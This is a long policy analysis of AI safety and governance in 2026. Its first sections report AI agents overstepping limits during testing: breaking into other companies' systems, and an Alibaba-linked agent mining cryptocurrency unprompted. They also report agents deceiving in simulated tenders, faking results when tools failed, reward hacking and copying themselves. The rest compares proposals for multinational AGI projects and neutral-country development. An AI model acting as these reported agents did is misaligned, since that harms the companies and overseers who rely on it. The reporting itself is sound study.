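Other American companies had the same problem. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The News International's *China’s AI agents are showing the same risks as US models* (2026) also lists OpenAI. That makes four of the five American companies in the safety index, including the three with the highest scores. The index doesn't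 reflect these incidents because its evidence stops in early June.

Nobody has reported a comparable break-in by a Chinese model. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, but it found no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control.

The closest Chinese case involves ROME, an agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba. In March 2026, without instructions to do so, it opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on the Reuters investigation, reports that security systems detected and blocked the activity. ROME seems to have had much the same fault as the American models, using means nobody had approved, but Alibaba's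 defences worked. The index's reviewers credited the company with handling its incident properly.

These incidents do not show that Chinese models are better aligned. A model has to be good at hacking before it can break into a company by accident, and American models are the best at it. American developers may also run more of these tests. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests would have about ten times as many accidents as an equally careful one that runs 100. American companies also chose to disclose these incidents, or confirmed them when asked, while a Chinese developer might report a similar accident only to its regulator.

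The incidents show that good safety paperwork doesn't prevent basic mistakes. Anthropic has the highest score in the index, but its testers connected a hacking test to the internet without realising it.

### The same test on both countries' models

Experiments that put American and Chinese models in the same situation do not depend on who reports accidents. Two research teams in China have run such experiments.

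The first team, from Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo and the security company 360, had AI agents bid for a client's contract in a simulation. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim about their abilities in 88%, 84% and 88% of tests. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds before bidding again, their deception rose by 12–20 percentage points. This rise must be on a different measure, because a rate of 88% can increase by at most 12 points. 黃 reports that the American models in the experiment gave similar results.

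This is a worrying result for both countries' models, because the agents had an incentive to exaggerate and learned to do it more, without anyone planting malicious instructions. However, tenders also reward people for exaggerating, and the models may have learned to do it from the many sales pitches in their training data.

The second team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 11 agents running on Chinese and American models with tasks they couldn't complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Some agents admitted the failure. Others guessed an answer, substituted a different source, simulated the results, or made up the missing file and carried on. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model says something false without any sign that it is wrong, because these agents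 had enough information to know that the task had failed.

Reuters reviewed about 200 documents to find such cases and reached a similar conclusion about the two countries. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, write that Chinese-powered agents have the same kinds of traits that caused alarm about American ones. Stan (2026), in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*, reports that some agents running on Chinese models also copied themselves in tests. But the review set out to find bad behaviour, so a list of 20 studies doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

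Irregular found a milder version in GLM-5.3. The testers told the model not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score while ignoring the rules. Training tends to produce it when developers reward success and can't fully check how the model achieved it. Developers in both Beijing and San Francisco have this problem.

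American government testers found a large gap between the two countries' models, while Chinese academics found hardly any. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. The Americans mostly tested whether outsiders could get a model to do harm, and the Chinese teams tested whether a model would lie or cheat on its own. American developers have put more effort into blocking misuse, but nobody has found a reliable way to stop models from lying or cheating.

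### Whether alignment is easier in one country

None of these results shows that technical alignment is easier in the United States or in China. To show that, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, released in the same way, on tests that give the models a chance to cheat. The tender and broken-tool experiments come closest, and they suggest that models from both countries share a problem. But each experiment included only a few models, so they could easily miss a moderate difference.

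Hijacking falls between misuse and misalignment, because a hijacked agent has stopped working for its user. The closed American models are still the most resistant to it, but GLM-5.2's results suggest that a company based in China can close much of the gap.

The United States could still have an advantage if better practices lead to better alignment later. Its leading companies do more testing, publish more research and give outsiders more access, which should help them notice a problem before it becomes a disaster. In the break-even calculation, that would mean a lower risk of losing control if an American developer won. No one knows how much lower the risk would be. The practices are recent, reviewers consider them inadequate for AGI, and companies are relaxing some of them under competitive pressure. An American developer would also probably be working with more powerful systems, which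 would make the same mistake more harmful.

If the index is a reasonable measure of how careful companies are, the company matters more than the country. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. Someone worried about loss of control would therefore learn more from knowing which company had built AGI than from knowing only that it was American.

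## Multinational projects in history and proposals for one to build AGI

Even if a company is careful about safety, it remains unclear who would control a working AGI. If no single government should have that power, several could build the system together in a multinational project that they sponsor and jointly oversee. The members could check each other and would have less reason to race. Governments have tried to share powerful technologies before, with mixed results.

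### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee looked for a way to keep other countries from building them. The committee's Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The report rejected letting countries run their own plants under international inspection, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. Under the proposal, a national plant of that kind would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have some.

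Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had picked, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Within a week the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and setting up controls later, and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

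Each side wanted the other to give something up first. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme while America still had bombs, and the Soviet proposal would have disarmed America in return for a promise. Stalin might have refused inspectors on any terms, so better drafting might not have saved the plan. But the same dispute over who goes first arises in any AI agreement that lets the leader keep working while everyone else stops.

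AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, which is that fewer companies make the key goods. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. AI is harder to control in other respects, because thieves can copy a model's weights, unlike a uranium mine, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Companies also own most AI technology, whereas the American government owned nearly all nuclear technology in 1946.

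*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an international research monopoly would face some of the obstacles that stopped international control of atomic energy. It presents joint safety research as more promising, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason.

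### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Accelerators had become too expensive for a university or a small country to build alone. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

The comparison with AI rests mainly on cost. Belfield calculates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Few companies could afford that, but a group of governments could.

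CERN, however, has few secrets to protect. An AGI project would have to guard its model from the most capable spies in the world. Bostrom (2025) asks in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* how it could do so with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. CERN can also work slowly. It approved its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, and no competitor was close to finishing one first. An AI project that took 14 years would be irrelevant by the time it finished. Politics has affected even CERN, which ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

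Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison. The United States leads it, allies share the cost, and countries that pay more get more technology and earlier deliveries. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The United States also keeps a lot of power over its partners. In 2019 it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had invested more than a billion dollars and its factories made parts for the plane.

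### Intelsat

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. It led in the technology, and COMSAT, the company Congress created for the purpose in 1962, easily raised $200 million from investors. But the country was losing the space race and wanted a quick success that would win friends in developing countries. The network that the telephone company AT&T was planning would mostly have served rich countries.

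In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to build a shared satellite system. Members paid for the system, earned a return, and got access to its inventions. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites, choosing them on price and quality.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1%, but 61% fits the other numbers better. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, diluting all the founders in proportion. That would reduce a 61% share to 50.6%, close to the guaranteed American minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports.

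For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members couldn't agree on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet. Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

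Intelsat's system covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. American dominance then declined roughly on schedule. The 1964 agreements had promised new negotiations, and the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the network. COMSAT had to give up managing the system by 1979. The new terms also made it easier to set up separate regional systems. The United States had earlier agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, only if it wasn't used commercially, and this condition helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

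Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power, and that allies will accept weak terms now in return for better ones later. That trade may not work for allies in an AGI project. Early control of a satellite network didn't make the United States strong enough to ignore its promise to renegotiate, but early control of AGI might make the leading country that strong if the project's first few years included an intelligence explosion.

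The military stakes are also higher. Intelsat could remain a mostly civilian business because armed forces built their own secret satellites, but an AGI that does civilian work could also plan a war. But America's allies have more to bargain with now. In the 1960s the United States needed their consent for ground stations and radio frequencies, but not their technology. Today American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines.

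### MAGIC, a single legal developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the most ambitious proposal. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and make cloud companies enforce the ban. They would also withhold advanced chips from countries that didn't join or didn't comply.

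MAGIC would work in a closed facility cut off from the internet, at a neutral site. Its scientists would know only what they needed for their own work, accept background checks and monitoring, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. They would move on to stronger systems only after succeeding. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as AI for medical research, and all members would share the benefits.

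This addresses loss of control more directly than the other proposals, because nobody would be left to race against. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, makes the same point about its global cap on computing power. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose voting rules or discuss whether governments would agree to the ban. Both omissions matter a great deal, because a monopoly on AGI would be the most powerful institution in history, and whoever controlled its board would control it.

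The limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, 10²⁴ operations per training run, is also out of date. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, roughly twenty times as much, and companies have since trained far larger models. A ban at that level would now have to stop training that an established industry already does. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility, and that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep.

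### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on what the US government might accept. The United States would found the project with eight allies. Four are its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is even more important to that industry, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

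The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Although the plan is meant to improve safety, this would bring AGI closer. Forethought accepts that because a large lead would let the project pause and resume development at the dangerous moments. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the model couldn't automate much AI research.

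Countries that stay outside but respect this limit would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of trade in AI and its products. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

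Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mainly proposes giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States make the rest. Whether that influence is real depends on the voting rules.

### Who would win a vote

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

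Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AGI, limiting what values the AGI may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

The first requirement is less of a safeguard than it seems, because its effect depends on which shares count:

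| Shares that count | Total | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If all shares are voted, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67%, just above the 66.7% they need. If the eight have equal stakes of about 1.9%, the United States needs all of them unless it finds support elsewhere. But an outside country that had bought 15% could replace all eight in this part of the count. A rich Gulf state might be willing to buy that much and vote with the United States.

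If companies bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone. It would reach two-thirds once 22% of the equity had no vote, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds.

The footnotes and the draft treaty at the end of the note leave unclear which count applies. The treaty text refers to a two-thirds "vote share", which most naturally means that a share without a vote doesn't count towards the total. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% for non-members may carry no votes either. In that case, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds alone. And since the 23% goes on sale in stages, the United States might have two-thirds from the first day, before any of it is sold.

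The need for consent from six of the nine founders would then be the only check on the United States in major decisions. This rule appears in Forethought's summary and its detailed table, but the draft treaty leaves it out. The omission is probably an oversight, since the table gives "meaningful constraints on US power" as the reason for the rule. Even so, governments that signed the draft as written could be agreeing to US control of all decisions.

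With the rule in place, the United States needs the support of five of its eight partners. Any four partners can block it, so the four chip countries could do so together. That is a respectable check, but all eight partners depend on the United States for trade or defence, and it would have to persuade or pressure only five.

The United States also has a veto, because it always holds more than a third of the votes. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the other members couldn't vote to enforce it against the United States. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions. Members would have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could set conditions for training, but without such conditions the United States could start a run by itself. It's also unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project to build the next one, which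 could be the most dangerous step.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites a general rule that requiring a larger majority slows decisions but leaves fewer countries open to being outvoted and exploited. Forethought's plan is near the fast end of this tradeoff, and it would be harder to persuade the US government to accept a plan with stronger checks.

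### Open global investment

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a new international body in time. In his model, called open global investment, one or more ordinary companies based in one country, probably the United States, would build AGI, and people all over the world would buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The home government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

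He thinks existing property law may be more reliable than an untested treaty. If influential people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A rival government that owns part of the leading company may also feel slightly less need to race it. The model requires little public money and is close to the present situation, since several AI developers already belong to listed companies.

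Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a nationalised American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of humanity. If they all owned equal stakes in a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90–0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

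Control of a company depends on voting rights as well as ownership, though. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the 1,000-vote shares were 1% of the total and all the others had one vote each, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). Bostrom says his numbers are only an illustration, and he wants voting rights to be widely distributed too. But founders rarely give up control. In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one commenter objected that the plan seems to legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors.

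The model would change who profits from AGI much more than whose law applies. The American government could still block the company's products, vet its staff and shut down development. Foreign shareholders, however many there were, could not have overruled the June export order against Anthropic by voting. A president could promise not to seize the company, but that promise wouldn't reliably bind the next president.

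### Whether a joint project would reduce racing

The strongest argument for merging projects is that developers could take their time. A joint project of America and its allies would have most of the world's best chips and much of its talent. It might therefore have a long enough lead to pause at a dangerous point.

But a merger would mainly end the race among Western companies, and China might respond by speeding up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several ways merging could make things worse. China could pool its own resources, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The new project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had created it to beat China might also find it hard to pause, however large their lead. In the race model, having fewer teams lowers the risk, but if the merger also raised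 enmity to its maximum, the risk could be higher than before.

Competition among Western companies has some benefits too. Companies look for faults in each other's models, and some publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. Regulation might limit the worst of the racing between companies without merging them.

Forethought's 2024 note concludes that one Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The 2026 note tentatively favours an international project over the other feasible options. These conclusions don't flatly contradict each other, since a project with nine founders has more checks than a purely American one. But *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the 2026 note, says in a footnote that it now seems more likely than before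 that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a joint project.

### Security, speed and the cost of a single mistake

More partners in a project mean more people who could leak its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, joined with the British scientists. But Belfield mentions that many of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding allies wouldn't have kept the bomb secret. A single project could have better security than a company. When Belfield was writing, no AI company could reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. A government-run project could impose background checks, sealed offices and travel limits, although many researchers might leave because of them. It would also be a more valuable target, so nobody knows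 whether its weights would be safer overall.

Speed is a bigger problem. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, which was fast for a treaty, and the permanent terms took another four years of negotiation and ratification. In 2026, the lead that an AGI treaty would be meant to manage is only months long. Governments could sign short interim terms first, as Intelsat's founders did, but that would leave the hardest questions until after AGI.

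A single project would also be a single point of failure, because everyone would depend on the same model and the same people to check it. If there were five developers, a flaw in one company's training method might not affect the others, and their staff might notice it. Forethought's 2024 note adds that a secret loyalty would be easier to hide in a single project's model, because few outsiders would have the skill to find it.

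Good internal controls would help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends auditors in addition to the usual government oversight, a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to theft of the weights or an internal power grab. But staff who answer to the project's leaders are a weak defence against those leaders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project could become powerful relative to any single member country.

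### Legitimacy and the exclusion of China

Several governments have a better claim to decide humanity's future than one government or one chief executive. Belfield ranks an allied project above both a national and a private one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, but the argument that adversaries would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an allied project is persuasive. American leaders kept the Manhattan Project secret from the vice president and nearly all of Congress, but they would find it much harder to hide plans for an AI-enabled attack from eight partner governments and several companies.

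The nine founding countries have only about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, and Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the rest of the world. If all other countries were in good standing, India would get roughly 1% of the equity without buying any, about half the average stake of the eight smaller founders. The profits could make that 1% enormously valuable, but it would give India's 1.4 billion people very little say in the project, and possibly none.

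Whether to include China is the hardest question for these proposals. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of espionage and the military uses of AI. MAGIC's designers hope that both countries would lead it. Forethought would invite China to buy shares but not to be a founder, because it assumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as one.

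To Beijing, Forethought's offer might look much like the Baruch Plan. China would have to stop its most advanced training while an American-controlled project went ahead, and would have to rely on a promise that nobody would use the result against it. If it refused, it would lose access to AI-related trade. The financial terms are better than any the Soviet Union was offered in 1946, and China might accept them if it was far behind or its leaders came to fear losing control of AI. While it is only a few months behind, it has a strong reason to continue its own training.

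### Whether the safeguards would survive a determined host

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought proposes two technical protections in case the US government tries to take over the project. The leaders of each founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the founders would divide the encrypted weights among themselves so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders.

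The mathematics for dividing a secret is simple and reliable. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the project could use to protect the key that unlocks the weights. It would hide the key as the value at zero of a random curve whose equation has six unknown numbers,

*f*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *a*₀ is the key. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve, and therefore the key. Five points reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power the holders have, because every possible key fits them equally well.

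But this protects the weights only while nobody is using them. The data centre has to unlock them to train or run the model, which the project would be doing almost all the time. A government with soldiers in the building, or with a few cooperative engineers, could try to copy the weights from the running machines, and its partners couldn't take back a copy once it had one. Chips that keep data encrypted during computation would make copying harder, but a state with physical possession, expert staff and plenty of time is the most difficult attacker to stop.

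Kill switches have a similar weakness if they depend on a message getting through, because the host could cut the cable. Bostrom's version avoids this. Each of *M* countries regularly sends the data centre a signed message, and the machines run only while at least *N* messages keep arriving, so cutting the cable stops them. Because not every country's message is needed, a single angry ally, or a hacker with one country's key, can't shut everything down, whereas Forethought's version might allow it. The host's engineers could still try to remove the mechanism from the chips, or move a stolen copy of the weights to one of the many commercial data centres in the United States.

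Forethought suspects that the United States wouldn't accept shared kill switches. Its alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if another member breaks the agreement. This is easier to enforce, since a country can certainly destroy chips it owns, but it can't reach the half on American soil. The plan resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal committee's idea of dispersing atomic plants so that nobody could seize them all. But the other founders would need a usable model as well as chips to match a host that had seized the project. If each had its own copy of the weights, the host would gain much less from a takeover, but spies could steal the weights from any of nine places.

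The United States has shut out nuclear partners before. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but after the war Congress stopped the exchange of atomic secrets with both countries. The US government today might not need soldiers to shut partners out of a multinational AGI project. Unless the treaty and American law clearly prevented it, the government could apply the export rules it used against Anthropic in June to bar the project's foreign staff from the laboratory in an evening.

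The allies' strongest leverage may be their role in the chip industry. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped supplying equipment and materials, American chip production would suffer badly over the following months and years. That would be a serious threat if AI progressed at an ordinary pace, but in a fast intelligence explosion, the host could get everything it wanted before the shortage mattered.

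These safeguards would therefore probably delay a takeover and make it obvious, which is useful while the other members can still respond. A president who knew that seizing the project would stop half its computers and cut off its supply of new chips might decide against it. After AGI, a host could have a system able to defeat the locks and replace the lost suppliers, and its partners would then be relying mainly on the host's goodwill.

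## Development in a neutral country

The partners in a multinational project have to worry about its host, so one alternative is to choose a host that people fear less. In *neutral-country development*, a developer that no major power controls would work in a state outside the rival blocs.

The case for developing frontier AI in a neutral country rests on three claims. Such a country has no rival to defeat, so it has less reason to turn AI into a weapon. More people around the world trust it. It is also too small to dominate anyone, even under a bad government.

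Neutral countries still arm themselves. Switzerland, for example, has conscription and exports weapons. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, finds that investment in AI with both military and civilian uses is accelerating worldwide, and says it may help smaller countries catch up with the leaders. A neutral country trying to reach the frontier would have good reason to take that money.

Switzerland is too small to dominate anyone today, but if AGI gives its owner as much power as Aschenbrenner expects, a Switzerland with AGI would be a superpower. Foreigners would have no more say over its government than they have over America's. If AGI gives its owner much less power, the choice of host isn't very important. Being small is a safeguard mainly in the years before AGI, when it also makes the project easier for a larger country to seize. Neutrality didn't protect Belgium, which Germany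 invaded in both world wars.

"Neutral" can mean different things. Switzerland and Austria are legally committed to staying out of wars between other countries, while India and the United Arab Emirates deal with both blocs without committing to either. "Middle power" is a broader term for countries that have some influence but aren't superpowers, and many of them, such as Germany, Canada and Japan, are American allies. Most proposals for a third frontier developer rely on these allies, so the result would be more like a new bloc than a neutral project.

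Any of these hosts would need chips, electricity, money, staff, good security, and a government able to refuse foreign demands.

### What Switzerland has built

Apertus is a language model from two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code, which is far more than most developers publish. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how they trained it on a public supercomputer that also serves climate and weather researchers. The main run took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. (A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour.)

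A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Apertus read about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. It is about 1/160 of the level at which Forethought's proposed project would require its members to ask permission.

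Apertus was cheap by industry standards. If renting a GPU costs $2–3 an hour, the main training run would have cost $12–18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre committed over 10 million GPU hours to the model and related scientific models.

Federico Magnolfi, who works for a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better but still well behind. The Zurich digital agency Liip tried it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56 on faithfulness, a measure of how well the available sources support an answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.84. The two models answered questions from different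 people, so the comparison is rough.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and it suits that job well. But Apertus is also what Switzerland, a rich, well-educated neutral country, has built so far, and building AGI would take far more.

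### What a frontier developer would cost

The most detailed budget for middle powers to build their own frontier developer comes from a sceptic. Leicht's *The Moonshot*, published just after the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, puts the total at about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would cost $275–300 billion, and staff about $65 billion, since the project would have to match American pay without offering valuable shares. Another $80 billion would go towards keeping the support of voters and industries, for instance through electricity subsidies. Leicht warns that the computing figures could be off by a lot, but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

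Switzerland couldn't do this alone:

| Need | Leicht's estimate | What Switzerland has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell class | 10,752 older Nvidia chips in its main AI supercomputer |
| Electricity | 5–6 gigawatts | Average use of about 6.5 gigawatts in the whole country |
| Money | $125 billion a year | Total federal spending of roughly $110 billion a year |
| Staff | About 3,150, many from leading labs | Over 800 researchers in its national AI initiative |

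The last Swiss figure comes from EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Leicht would build the project around the EU, Canada and Australia, and mentions Switzerland only as one of the countries that might be invited to cooperate.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It proposes that "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with some strength in AI, pool their resources. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures are far below Leicht's, partly because they cover one run and one cluster rather than a whole company for four years.

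Europe is short of computing power even for that. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They were counting on five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 chips. Together, these would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan. The EU only opened its call, now for seven gigafactories, in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), so 2027 now looks optimistic.

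Talent may be less of a problem. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this figure would include a French researcher who has lived in California for 20 years, and the project would have to persuade that person to move. Leicht proposes offering about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each.

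On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a smaller project with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

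EFAI would get 100 million GPU hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly as many as Switzerland's supercomputer already has. EFAI's whole budget would pay for about a sixth of the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

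EFAI will therefore look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, instead of trying to outspend the Americans. Leicht thinks this is worth trying but unlikely to succeed, since a better-equipped American company would probably find any breakthrough first. All seven founding countries are also NATO members, so China would have little reason to regard EFAI as neutral if it succeeded.

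### How far American rules reach

Even with enough money, a neutral developer would still need someone to sell it the chips. Switzerland's supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips and was built by HPE, and both companies are American. Coles and colleagues' paper lists engineers from both as co-authors. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, exempting 18 close allies but not Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

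The United States can influence foreign companies, as it has with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. After American lobbying, the Dutch government never let ASML ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted some older machines too, and Bloomberg later reported that ASML had cancelled some deliveries at Washington's request weeks before the restrictions took effect. American officials also had legal leverage, because their export rules can cover foreign products that contain American technology, and ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. The Netherlands is an American ally with its own worries about China, so it might have agreed to some of the restrictions anyway. A neutral country would have less reason to agree, but American rules could still apply to its companies.

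A newer rule applies to the use of chips as well as their sale. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. A neutral host would presumably want to treat American and Chinese customers alike, but it would need a US licence if it used Nvidia chips and sold much of their time to Chinese companies.

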